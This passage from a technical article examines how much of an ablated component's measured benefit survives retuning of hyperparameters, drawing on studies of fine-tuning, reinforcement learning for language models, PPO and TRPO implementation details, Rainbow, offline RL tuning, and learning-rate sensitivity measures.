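Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The gradient of this loss is −1/p times the gradient of p. A token with p = 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 100, while one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, so a few low-probability tokens can dominate training.

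*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model assigns to that token. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so it cancels the gradient's 1/p factor. Removing the multiplication gives ordinary fine-tuning. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.92% to 18.01%, and DFT raised it to 31.58%. Both used a learning rate of 0.00005.

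Wu and colleagues compared DFT with ordinary fine-tuning at four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and DFT scored higher at all four. DFT multiplies the loss by a number below one, which also makes the gradients smaller, so its benefit could have come from an effectively lower learning rate. But both methods did best at the two middle rates and noticeably worse at the lowest, so lowering the rate did not let ordinary fine-tuning match DFT.

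DFT is ahead even at the rate that suits ordinary fine-tuning best, and its own best rate can only match or widen that lead. DFT must therefore also lead when each method uses its own best rate from the same list. Wu and colleagues show the sweep's scores only as a graph, so the exact share of the gap that survives retuning is unknown. But 0.00005 was one of the two best rates for both methods, so most of the 13.57-point gap probably survives. An appendix reports 30.67% for DFT in what appears to be the same experiment, which suggests that repeated runs may vary by about a point, far too little to explain the gap.

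The sweep covered only one model, and it varied the learning rate and batch size separately. Changing the training data and the number of epochs made more difference. When Wu and colleagues switched to a higher-quality set of worked solutions and trained for three epochs, ordinary fine-tuning reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. The gap shrank to 9.03 points, so part of the original gap arose because ordinary fine-tuning did poorly with the original data and training length.

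The result reversed on factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. DFT reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, including those that state facts it hasn't learned. A gain that survives a learning-rate search may therefore not carry over to another task.

### When the learning rate can't supply what is missing

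Retuning the remaining hyperparameters probably can't replace what some components provide. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of practice problems in reinforcement learning for language models. The training method it uses, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. As the model improves, this happens for more of the problems in a fixed set.

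Frontier learning generates new problems throughout training. It concentrates on difficulty levels that the model solves only some of the time, and makes small random changes to those levels to find slightly harder ones. Faro and colleagues tested it on DICE, a task in which the model calculates exact probabilities for dice rolls. After 500 training steps, frontier learning reached 71.8% accuracy, averaged over four seeds, while the best of six other ways of choosing problems reached 33.3%. Most of the alternatives stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps.

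A higher learning rate doesn't help with a problem that has a zero gradient, since any multiple of zero is zero. This is a good reason to expect much of the 38.5-point gap to survive retuning, but it isn't proof, because a better rate might let one of the alternatives learn to solve harder problems before the easy ones run out. Faro and colleagues varied the step size for only two of the six alternatives, so the comparison with the other four rests on a single step size.

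They also removed parts of frontier learning, using the same training protocol. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 33.5% without the small changes to difficulty levels, and to 62.5% without random exploration of new levels. Retuning would have to more than double the reduced method's score to close the first gap. The second gap is 9.3 points, and the reported spreads were 6.2 points for the full method and 4.5 for the reduced one. A modest improvement from retuning, combined with chance variation between seeds, could account for much of that difference.

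### How much room published baselines leave

A component's measured benefit can include gains from tuning only if the baseline still has room to improve. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much room is typical. They gave AI coding agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks and asked the agents to improve the scores. Each run had eight GPUs and 12 hours. The agents could use only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored the results on test data.

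On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result. The strongest on average, Claude Opus 4.6, had a mean relative improvement of 10.4%. Hyperparameter tuning was among the main strategies in 56% of its runs, compared with 44% for the GPT-5.4 agent and 48% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent. Most of the other changes were also routine, such as larger networks or extra data augmentation. If a researcher adds a new component to one of these models and tunes only the new version, some of this available improvement will be counted as the component's benefit.

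The 10.4% reflects changes to components as well as tuning, so it doesn't measure what tuning alone can achieve. The agents' largest gain was on PFDelta, a benchmark for predicting the flow of power through an electrical grid. Claude Opus 4.6 added a new term to the loss, tripled the weight of an existing term and changed the learning-rate schedule, which together cut the error by 64.4%. The total doesn't show how much the new term contributed. To find out, a researcher would have to remove it and then retune the existing term's weight and the schedule.

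A second experiment suggests that tuning and other routine changes had left room for further improvement. Zhong and colleagues gave the agents extra instructions encouraging them to read the scientific literature and to prefer ambitious ideas to small adjustments. Claude Opus 4.6's mean improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. On PFDelta, the agent used the physical error in the power flows as its main training loss and refined each prediction with the same physics, which brought the reduction in error to 91.0%. But the instructions also covered how to use the GPUs more efficiently, so some of the extra improvement may have come from running more experiments.

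### The measured gaps compared

The table covers the comparisons that tested more than one learning rate or decay setting. The PiSSA row is the only one in which the shared settings were the best ones for the full method.

| Comparison | Gap at shared settings | Retuned gap | Surviving share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled or ordinary weight decay, 1.9 million weights per token | 0.0350 bits per byte | 0.0026 | 7% | Shared settings poor for both |
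| The same, 15 million weights per token | 0.0241 bits per byte | 0.0051 | 21% | One seed; best settings outside the sweep |
| PiSSA or plain LoRA, Gemma-3-1B | 3.14 points | 0.22 | 7% | Retuned gap within noise |
| LoRA-GA or plain LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.24 points | At most 0.08 | Below 1% | One seed; very low shared rate |
| DFT or ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13.57 points | Positive | Probably most | Four learning rates; one model |

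## How far do deep reinforcement learning results swing with tuning and seeds?

All the surviving shares above come from language models that learned from fixed examples. A poor hyperparameter setting can do more damage when the policy generates its own training data, and researchers have documented large swings in reinforcement learning results since at least 2017. Some of these studies removed components, while others compared whole algorithms and so tell us less about ablations.

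### Ten identical runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues collected some of the early evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), mostly on two simulated robots. Hopper has one leg and must hop forward, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. The score is the total reward in an episode. Starting from default settings, they changed one thing at a time: the network, the reward scale, the codebase or the seed. Most of their results are averages over five runs.

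Changing the network had the largest effect on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm designed to limit how much each update changes the policy. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The other settings stayed frozen, and each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much on average. Henderson and colleagues point out that a larger network may need a different learning rate or limit on its updates. The score of 61 is therefore weak evidence against larger networks in general.

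Results also varied with the codebase. Three public versions of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), PPO's predecessor, scored differently with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, a second version 834 and OpenAI's version 205. On Hopper, OpenAI's version scored highest of the three. If a researcher takes the full method from one codebase and the reduced method from another, differences like these become part of the removed component's measured effect.

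They also multiplied the rewards by a constant before training an algorithm called DDPG. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with some multipliers below 0.01, and adding layer normalisation changed how the multiplier affected performance. An ablation of layer normalisation could therefore give different results depending on the multiplier.

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and a different seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' averages over the whole of training with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. The test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. With a p-value that low, a researcher would normally conclude that the groups had used different methods, but only their seeds differed.

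One striking split of ten runs into two groups of five shows that an ablation with five seeds per row can produce a large, apparently significant gap for a component that does nothing. It doesn't tell us how often this happens, because there are 126 ways to split the runs. Some papers at the time used fewer than five runs, or reported only the best of several.

Large gaps can also be statistically inconclusive. On a third robot, Walker2d, an algorithm called ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81% lower to 112% higher. Henderson and colleagues suggest using power calculations to estimate how many runs are enough.

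### PPO without its implementation details

PPO and TRPO are both designed to keep the new policy close to the old one, because data from the old policy is unreliable for evaluating a very different one. TRPO limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO computes the ratio of each taken action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips this ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further doesn't improve the training objective. Many researchers attributed PPO's higher scores to this clipping.

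Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested another explanation. They found nine details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentions only briefly or leaves out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. They ablated four of them:

- limiting how far the network's estimates of future reward can change in one update
- dividing rewards by a running standard deviation
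- a particular way of setting the starting weights
- lowering the learning rate during training

They trained all 16 on/off combinations of four components on Walker2d and on Humanoid, a more complex robot. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates with five seeds per rate and kept the rate with the best average reward. This is a retuned ablation, although they retuned only the learning rate. It also covers more than a leave-one-out design, because each component appears with every combination of the other three.

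In Engstrom and colleagues' grid, reward scaling, the starting weights and lowering the learning rate during training each had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest reward only with all three. Limiting the reward estimates was not among the changes with a significant effect. They did not run the same combinations with the learning rate frozen rather than retuned, so we can't calculate what share of the frozen-rate effect survives retuning.

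They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the implementation details. They chose the settings for each version by grid search and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

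PPO with the details beats TRPO without them, which is roughly the comparison earlier papers had made, by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but trails by 224 on Humanoid. Much of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the details, but how much depends on the task and on whether both algorithms have them or neither does.

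Engstrom and colleagues concluded that implementation details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. On each task, the largest effect of adding the details was two to four times the largest effect of switching algorithms. But for TRPO with the details, the search also covered which details to include, while PPO used a standard set. Some of TRPO's 224-point lead on Humanoid may come from that wider search.

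They also removed the clipping itself and searched for new settings:

| Task | Score with clipping | Score without | Learning rate with clipping | Learning rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

Without clipping, the selected learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower. If the ablation had frozen the learning rate, the unclipped version would have taken much larger steps, and clipping would probably have looked more important than it is.

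A lower learning rate may partly replace clipping. At the start of each update, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is one and clipping has no effect on the first step. The step size then strongly affects how far the policy moves. In these experiments, PPO's ratios regularly went outside the intended range even with clipping. But the search without clipping also changed other settings, such as the limits on rewards and gradients, so the learning rate may not explain the whole recovery.

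Engstrom and colleagues concluded that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. With a tolerance of 10%, their scores support this on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d removing clipping lowered the score by 13%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The small gain from removing it on Humanoid is within the noise. That gain also can't show that perfectly tuned clipping does harm, because tuning could make the limit loose enough to switch clipping off.

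### What Rainbow's ablations held fixed

The best-known ablation in deep reinforcement learning, in *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), used a different design. The paper combined six published improvements to DQN, or deep Q-network, in one agent. DQN learns to play Atari games by predicting the total future reward from each possible action, and it trains on repeated samples of its stored experience. On 57 games, Rainbow's median score was 223% of a human expert's, compared with 164% for the best earlier agent tested.

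They then removed one component at a time:

| Component | What it does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Trains more often on experiences the network predicted badly | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | Uses three actual rewards, instead of one, before relying on a prediction | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the range of possible future rewards as well as the average | No drop for 40 million frames, then a growing one |
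| Noisy networks | Explores by adding learned noise to the network | Lower median, but some games improved |
| Duelling network | Estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each action | No significant change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | Reduces overestimation of future rewards | Little change in the median |

Hessel and colleagues lightly tuned the full Rainbow agent by hand, starting from the values in each component's original paper and adjusting the most sensitive ones in turn. They tried three learning rates, three priority strengths, and one, three or five steps for multi-step learning. All versions of Rainbow then used the same learning rate, 0.0000625, on all 57 games. They report no separate search for the reduced agents. The ablations essentially kept hyperparameters frozen, except for a few settings that had to change with the component, such as the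 exploration schedule when they removed the noisy networks.

If the settings were close to Rainbow's best, retuning the ablated agents could only have narrowed their gaps to the full agent. A researcher could therefore probably remove the duelling network or double Q-learning from this agent without losing much on the median game. The large drops from removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning are then upper limits on the losses that would remain after retuning. The full agent beat each of these last two ablations in 53 of the 57 games, so it would be surprising if retuning closed either gap completely, but we can't calculate from these results how much of each would remain.

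The result for double Q-learning also depends on a fixed setting. Rainbow's distributional component can only represent total future rewards between −10 and 10, and the actual totals were often above 10. Rainbow therefore tended to underestimate them, so double Q-learning had little overestimation to correct. Hessel and colleagues warn that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

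The compute needed for retuning helps explain the choice not to retune. One run took about ten days on one GPU, so testing one configuration on all 57 games took about 570 GPU-days. Trying just the other two learning rates on all six reduced agents, with one seed each, would have taken nearly 19 GPU-years.

The ranking of Rainbow's components may not hold elsewhere. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron and Castro revisited Rainbow in 2021 and argued that its components can interact differently on smaller benchmarks. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) removed multi-step learning, double Q-learning and prioritised replay, one at a time, from an agent that controls simulated robots. The final reward generally changed little. The components mostly made learning faster on the harder tasks, although double Q-learning and prioritised replay did help on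 Humanoid.

### Sampling interacting choices together

A researcher can also vary a component and its related settings together. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) did this with more than 50 choices, training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They warn that changing one choice while keeping interacting ones fixed may be misleading. But sampling all the choices at random doesn't work either, because almost every configuration then includes at least one value bad enough to prevent learning.

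They therefore put choices that were likely to interact into eight groups and sampled one group at a time, keeping everything else at a configuration known to work well. They added the learning rate to every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices. This design would still miss interactions between choices in different groups.

Andrychowicz and colleagues judged each choice by the 95th percentile of scores across all the configurations that used it, which is roughly the score expected from the best of 20 random configurations. For a component that is either on or off, comparing these percentiles amounts to retuning each version with about 20 trials.

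The effect of a component often depended on the task. Normalising the network's estimates of future reward was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it significantly reduced performance on Walker2d. Normalising the agent's observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Limiting changes in the estimates of future reward reduced performance at every limit tested. This was the one detail that Engstrom and colleagues did not find necessary for PPO's best scores.

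Some of the benefits appeared to come from a setting that changed along with the component. The robots accept actions only between −1 and 1, and squashing the network's outputs smoothly into this range worked 30% better on HalfCheetah than clipping them. But squashing also makes the agent's first actions smaller, which helps on its own. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect this explains most of the difference.

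Their results on PPO's loss can be right even if PPO can often do without clipping, as Engstrom and colleagues found, because the two studies removed different things. PPO's loss did best on four of the five robots. It also stayed ahead on the two hardest, Humanoid and Ant, when they chose the best loss-specific settings for each alternative. The simplest alternative, the plain policy gradient, did badly on every robot, probably because it can't make several passes over the same data. But it also lacks PPO's probability ratio, which Engstrom and colleagues kept when they removed the clipping.

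### Tuning ten algorithms on 114 datasets

The broadest evidence on tuning and seeds comes from Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They studied offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded behaviour without trying out actions itself. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets come from simulated robots and mazes, where actions are continuous quantities such as forces, and half from Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. They tried about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset.

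On 49 datasets, the reinforcement learning algorithm BCQ scored higher than IQL with published settings, but IQL scored higher after tuning. Both algorithms try to avoid relying on value estimates for actions unlike those in the recorded data. BCQ considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, while IQL improves its policy without evaluating unfamiliar actions. This result is mainly a comparison of whole algorithms.

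But the code also changed. Omi and colleagues used the original researchers' programs for the untuned results and a common software library for the tuned ones. Given how much the TRPO codebases differed, we can't attribute the reversal to tuning alone.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by comparing default and tuned settings in the same library. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets zero and the policy that produced the data gets one. Over 25 environments and six algorithms, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with the library's default settings and 0.93 after tuning. New defaults they derived from good configurations in other environments reached 0.70. Comparing a tuned method with one at its defaults could therefore create a large gap between two equally good methods.

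With continuous actions, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 search trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The ranking depends on differences between scores, which may be very small, so a search can find good settings for every algorithm before it reliably identifies the best one. On Atari, the ranking was nearly final within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores continued to rise.

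Omi and colleagues compared these smaller searches with their full search of about 200 trials. Agreement must be perfect once a smaller search includes all the same trials. A completely new search of 50 trials might therefore agree less well than these results suggest.

They also compared how much scores varied between configurations and between seeds. To measure the variation between seeds, they trained one good configuration for each pair of algorithm and dataset with five seeds. Scores varied more between configurations in 92% of 731 pairs, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about the same size.

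The 92% partly reflects how wide the search was. For most algorithms, the learning rate could take any value from 0.00001 to 0.01, and a narrower range would have produced less variation. The similarity among the best configurations matters more for a retuned ablation, which compares two methods near their best settings, where seeds could easily explain a difference between two configurations. In a frozen ablation, the reduced method may be running at a poor configuration, and more seeds would only measure that poor result more precisely.

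Omi and colleagues found that, for most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters were most strongly related to the score, but which ones often differed between datasets. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari. With continuous actions, another setting often mattered most, such as network size for one algorithm and the weight given to distant rewards for another. Tuning only the learning rate could therefore leave much of a reduced method's shortfall in place. However, the study measured importance by rank correlation, which can miss a setting that works best in the middle of its range, as learning rates often do.

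The choice of datasets also affected which algorithm won. In random sets of ten drawn from the 57 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25% of the time. With sets of 20, this fell to about 15%. More tuning and seeds would not remove this disagreement.

One of their comparisons comes close to a retuned ablation of a single component. It compares behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, with a version that first discards the recordings with the lowest rewards. Apart from a hyperparameter that controls how many recordings to discard, the two search spaces were the same, and each version had 200 trials per dataset.

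On Atari, the version with filtering averaged 0.986 and plain behaviour cloning averaged 0.953, a gap much smaller than the confidence intervals of about ±0.1. The effect of filtering differed greatly between games. It raised the score from 1.09 to 2.58 on Asterix but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67 on Ice Hockey.

With perfect tuning, filtering couldn't have lowered the score, because the search included the option of discarding nothing. But each score averages the best quarter of configurations, and for the filtered version these use different amounts of filtering. This measure therefore penalises a component that works only at carefully chosen strengths. Omi and colleagues did not run the comparison with frozen hyperparameters.

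### From whole algorithms to components

Rainbow's ablations removed components while keeping hyperparameters essentially frozen. The ablations that tested 16 combinations of PPO details and the removal of clipping retuned them, and the 250,000-agent study compared many individual choices in a similar way. The IQL and BCQ result and the comparison of PPO with TRPO concern whole algorithms. The swings are clearly large, but none of these studies reports both a frozen and a retuned gap for the same component, so the share of the gap that survives retuning in deep reinforcement learning is unmeasured here.

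Reversals between whole algorithms are a poor guide to how often retuning would reverse an ablation. IQL and BCQ each have hyperparameters that the other lacks, and those can't be frozen across the two. A full and a reduced method share nearly all of their settings, so the best values are probably closer together and the reduced method probably loses less performance when it isn't retuned. The best values can still differ widely, however, since removing clipping lowered the best learning rate by a factor of at least five.

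Evidence about tuning a single algorithm applies more directly to ablations, because a reduced method is itself an algorithm that needs tuning. If an algorithm's score roughly doubles between default and tuned settings, a reduced method that keeps the full method's settings could also score far below its best. Rankings also settle slowly during tuning, so even when both methods are retuned, the gap between them can remain uncertain after their best scores have nearly levelled off.

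The figure of 25 to 50 trials applies less well here. It comes from searches over as many as 12 hyperparameters at once, and a researcher who retunes only one or two may need far fewer. It also comes from offline learning, where the policy doesn't affect its training data. PPO and DQN train on data collected by the policy being trained, so a small difference early in training may grow, and seeds may account for more of the variation than they did in these experiments.

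## When is it right to keep the settings frozen?

Researchers have good reasons to freeze their settings, even though several of the gaps above that were measured with frozen settings nearly disappeared after retuning. A frozen ablation changes only one thing, leaves no hyperparameter search for the researcher to manipulate, resembles what many users do, and takes far less compute. Comparing only the best scores after retuning can also miss a real benefit, because some components mainly make a method easier to tune.

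### Direct and total effects

If the learning rate changes along with the component, the two final scores don't show how much each change contributed. Freezing the learning rate avoids this problem.

Suppose a painkiller lets patients with bad knees walk more, and the walking makes them fitter. The drug's total effect on fitness includes the benefit of the extra walking, which is its indirect effect. Its direct effect is the difference it makes when treated and untreated patients walk the same distance.

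In an ablation, the component is like the drug, and the remaining hyperparameters are like the walking. The retuned gap is the total effect, and the frozen gap is the direct effect at the full method's best settings. The indirect effect is the negative of the reduced method's shortfall. For the photograph classifier, the total effect of weight decay is 2 points, the direct effect is 6 and the indirect effect is −4.

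The direct effect helps explain how a component works. For example, comparing only the best scores would not have revealed that batch normalisation did not help Bjorck and colleagues' network at a low learning rate. But the direct effect can differ at every setting, as in the invented example with five learning rates, so a frozen result means little unless the researcher also reports the settings.

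This case differs from the medical one because a learning rate changes only if somebody searches for a new one, whereas patients in less pain walk more without being told to. If a team removes a component and never retunes, the gap measured with frozen settings is the total effect of the removal for that team.

### A learning rate fixed on purpose

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately froze the learning rate. They proposed two components for training language models by reinforcement learning. One adapts the learning rate to the noise in the gradient. The other is a new reward baseline, which here means a number subtracted from each answer's reward rather than a simpler method used for comparison. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average gradient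 unchanged, but a well-chosen number makes the gradient less noisy.

A common method called RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Huang and colleagues use a weighted average instead. For answer i, they subtract:

bᵢ = Σ sⱼRⱼ / Σ sⱼ, summing over all the other answers j

Rⱼ is the reward for answer j, including a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The weight sⱼ is the squared size of the gradient of that answer's log-probability, so answers with larger gradients count for more. If all the weights are equal, this is the average RLOO uses, so RLOO is close to the reduced method for this component.

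Huang and colleagues compared their new reward baseline with four existing methods, all at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They fixed the rate to avoid "confounding from learning-rate adaptation", the other component of their method. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems for up to 285 steps. The new baseline scored highest on all four benchmarks. It beat RLOO by 1.2 to 7.5 points, and it beat GRPO on GSM8K by 0.3 points, or about four questions. The paper reports no error bars for accuracy, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

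Comparing the new reward baseline with RLOO at a shared learning rate is reasonably fair, because both methods have the same average gradient and therefore take the same average step. Huang and colleagues derived a formula in which the best learning rate rises as the gradient becomes less noisy. With the noise levels they measured, the formula puts the best rate for the new baseline only about 25% above RLOO's. By comparison, PiSSA's best rate was up to ten times lower than plain LoRA's.

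The comparison with GRPO is less clean because GRPO probably took larger steps at the same learning rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, which is at most 0.5 if a correct answer earns one and a wrong answer zero. With eight answers per problem, as in this experiment, GRPO's adjusted rewards are therefore at least 1.75 times as large as RLOO's. Huang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, in which a gradient 1.75 times as large has the same effect as a learning rate 1.75 times as high. Their cap on the gradient's size would reduce this difference only on steps that reached the cap. They corrected their noise measurements for differences in gradient size between methods, but they didn't adjust the learning rates.

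The experiment supports the claim that the new reward baseline did better in these runs at a learning rate of 0.01. It doesn't show that the new baseline would still lead if each method used its own best rate, and Huang and colleagues describe no search that led to 0.01. When they turned on the adaptive learning rate, it averaged 0.0107, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.29 points. That gain is more than four times the new baseline's lead over GRPO, so a modest change to the learning-rate schedule, or chance, could outweigh the lead.

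Huang and colleagues also didn't need a shared learning rate to isolate the reward baseline. They could have turned off the adaptive rule and tuned a constant rate for each method, which would have avoided the same confounding and shown whether the lead remained after tuning.

### Freedom to choose the search

Keeping the settings frozen leaves no second search for a researcher to manipulate. With retuning, someone who wants a component to look necessary could search a poor range for the reduced method or stop its search early. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, argue that even automated searches depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the search space.

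Even in a frozen comparison, the researcher chooses the shared settings, and this choice can decide the result. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PiSSA beat plain LoRA at some shared learning rates and trailed it at others. A researcher who froze the learning rate could report either result, and readers would not see the other. A search at least leaves a record of the ranges, the trials and their scores. Researchers can also commit to the ranges and the number of trials before they start, just as Xin committed in advance to the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

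### Defaults and cost

Many people run a method with its default settings and never tune it, so the best score after a long search is a poor guide to the results they will get. Kasimbeg and colleagues argue that the real burden is retuning for every new task. A method whose settings worked everywhere after one extensive search would effectively have no hyperparameters.

However, people who adopt the reduced method will run it at its own defaults, which may differ from the full method's settings. A fair comparison for these users runs each method at the single configuration that works best for it across many tasks.

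The quality of the defaults can affect the result. On eight tasks, Kasimbeg and colleagues tested optimisers that set their own learning rates. These did poorly with the defaults from the literature. When the researchers searched for settings that worked well on all eight tasks at once, the best of these optimisers improved greatly but still scored slightly below NadamW, a variant of Adam whose defaults came from a similar search. The researchers chose and tested the new defaults on the same eight tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on other tasks.

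A frozen ablation is the right test for someone who plans to remove part of a working training pipeline and leave the rest unchanged. An engineer might want to delete hard-to-maintain code but have no time to retune the pipeline. The performance gap between the pipeline with and without that code, both run at the current settings, estimates how much performance the engineer will lose.

The compute needed for retuning is also a serious reason to keep the settings frozen. Even a small search for each of Rainbow's reduced agents would have taken nearly 19 GPU-years. It can be reasonable to stop at the frozen ablation. If removing a component makes little difference to performance at the full method's best settings, no second search is needed. If it makes a large difference, a search is more worthwhile when the component adds compute to every future training run, and there are ways to reduce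 the compute the search takes.

### Components that make a method easier to tune

A component that adds nothing at the best settings may still be worth keeping if it makes training work across many more settings. This is the best reason not to judge a component only by the gap that remains after retuning. A developer who can afford only one full-size training run may care more about avoiding a failed run than about getting a slightly better result.

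Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, proposed a measure called learning-rate sensitivity. A researcher trains a model at several learning rates η and averages how far the losses are above the best one:

learning-rate sensitivity = average over η of [min(loss at η, loss before training) − best loss]

Because of the minimum, a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained model. Wortsman and colleagues used seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. A sensitivity close to zero means nearly all of these rates work almost equally well.

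Wortsman and colleagues applied the measure to qk-layernorm, which is used in the attention layers of a language model. These layers compute a query and a key for each token, and compare queries with keys to determine how much each token should influence another. At high learning rates, the comparison scores can grow until almost all the influence goes to a single token, and training fails. Qk-layernorm normalises the queries and keys before the comparison, and a model with 1.2 billion weights that used it trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, models diverged at lower rates, and the highest workable rate fell as model size increased. From the trend in smaller models, the researchers predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would diverge at 0.01 without qk-layernorm, and it did. A developer who reused a small model's learning rate without qk-layernorm could therefore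 lose an expensive run.

A frozen ablation at one learning rate can't measure this benefit, though. In the invented example, the full and reduced methods both average 4.5 points below their peaks across the five rates, so they are equally sensitive and the component only moves the best rate. The frozen gap of 6.5 points would look the same if the component had widened the range of good rates instead. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to run both methods over a range of learning rates, and those runs also give the retuned gap. This argument supports reporting the whole sweep. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends looking at the shape of the curve from such a sweep, since a flat curve means settings will be easy to choose for deployment.

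Learning-rate sensitivity depends on the range of rates over which it is computed. Wortsman and colleagues compared two forms of weight decay whose best learning rates could differ. For one form, they computed the sensitivity over two ranges and kept the lower value, because the second range was sometimes better centred on the best rate. They also warn that the measure can become meaningless if a component changes what the learning rate does.

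Low sensitivity to the learning rate is also less useful if the best rate is easy to predict. Wortsman and colleagues tested μParam, which adjusts learning rates to the width of the network. It didn't reduce sensitivity, but the best rate stayed the same as the models grew. They point out that sensitivity then matters little in practice, because a developer can find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one.

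### Tuning once or for every task

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method depends on fresh tuning for each task. They first rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable, and then compute:

sensitivity = average of the best scores on each task − best average score of any single configuration

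Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 on the first of two tasks and 0.3 on the second, another scores 0.4 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 on both. Tuning separately for each task gives an average of 0.85, and the best single configuration averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.15. A method that works only in a narrow range of learning rates is highly sensitive to the learning rate, but its sensitivity on this measure is zero if that range is the same for every task.

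One study tested PPO with and without six kinds of normalisation on five simulated robots. It tried 625 configurations of four hyperparameters, with 200 runs of each on every robot, which took about 4.5 GPU-years. None of the six both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity to the hyperparameters. The three that normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised both the score and the sensitivity.

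For two of these three, the sensitivity rose more than the tuned score did. The best single configuration's score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so that score must have fallen. On these estimates, the two components help a researcher who tunes PPO separately for each robot and harm one who uses the same settings for all of them. Both researchers could run careful ablations and reach opposite conclusions. Adkins and colleagues caution that the results depend on the choice of tasks and on how finely the search covers each hyperparameter.

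### Two Muon variants with similar best losses

Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent*, provide a good example of a component with a small retuned gap and a large effect on tuning. They studied MuonAdam, the usual combination of Muon with Adam for the weights that Muon doesn't train. They then added a component called Momo, which limits the step size:

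step size = min(η, (F − F*) / ‖m‖)

F is an estimate of the current loss based on recent steps, F* is a floor that the researcher expects the loss to stay above, and ‖m‖ is the size of the average recent gradient. If a step of size η would take the predicted loss below the floor, Momo shortens the step. This limit therefore matters most when the researcher has set the learning rate too high.

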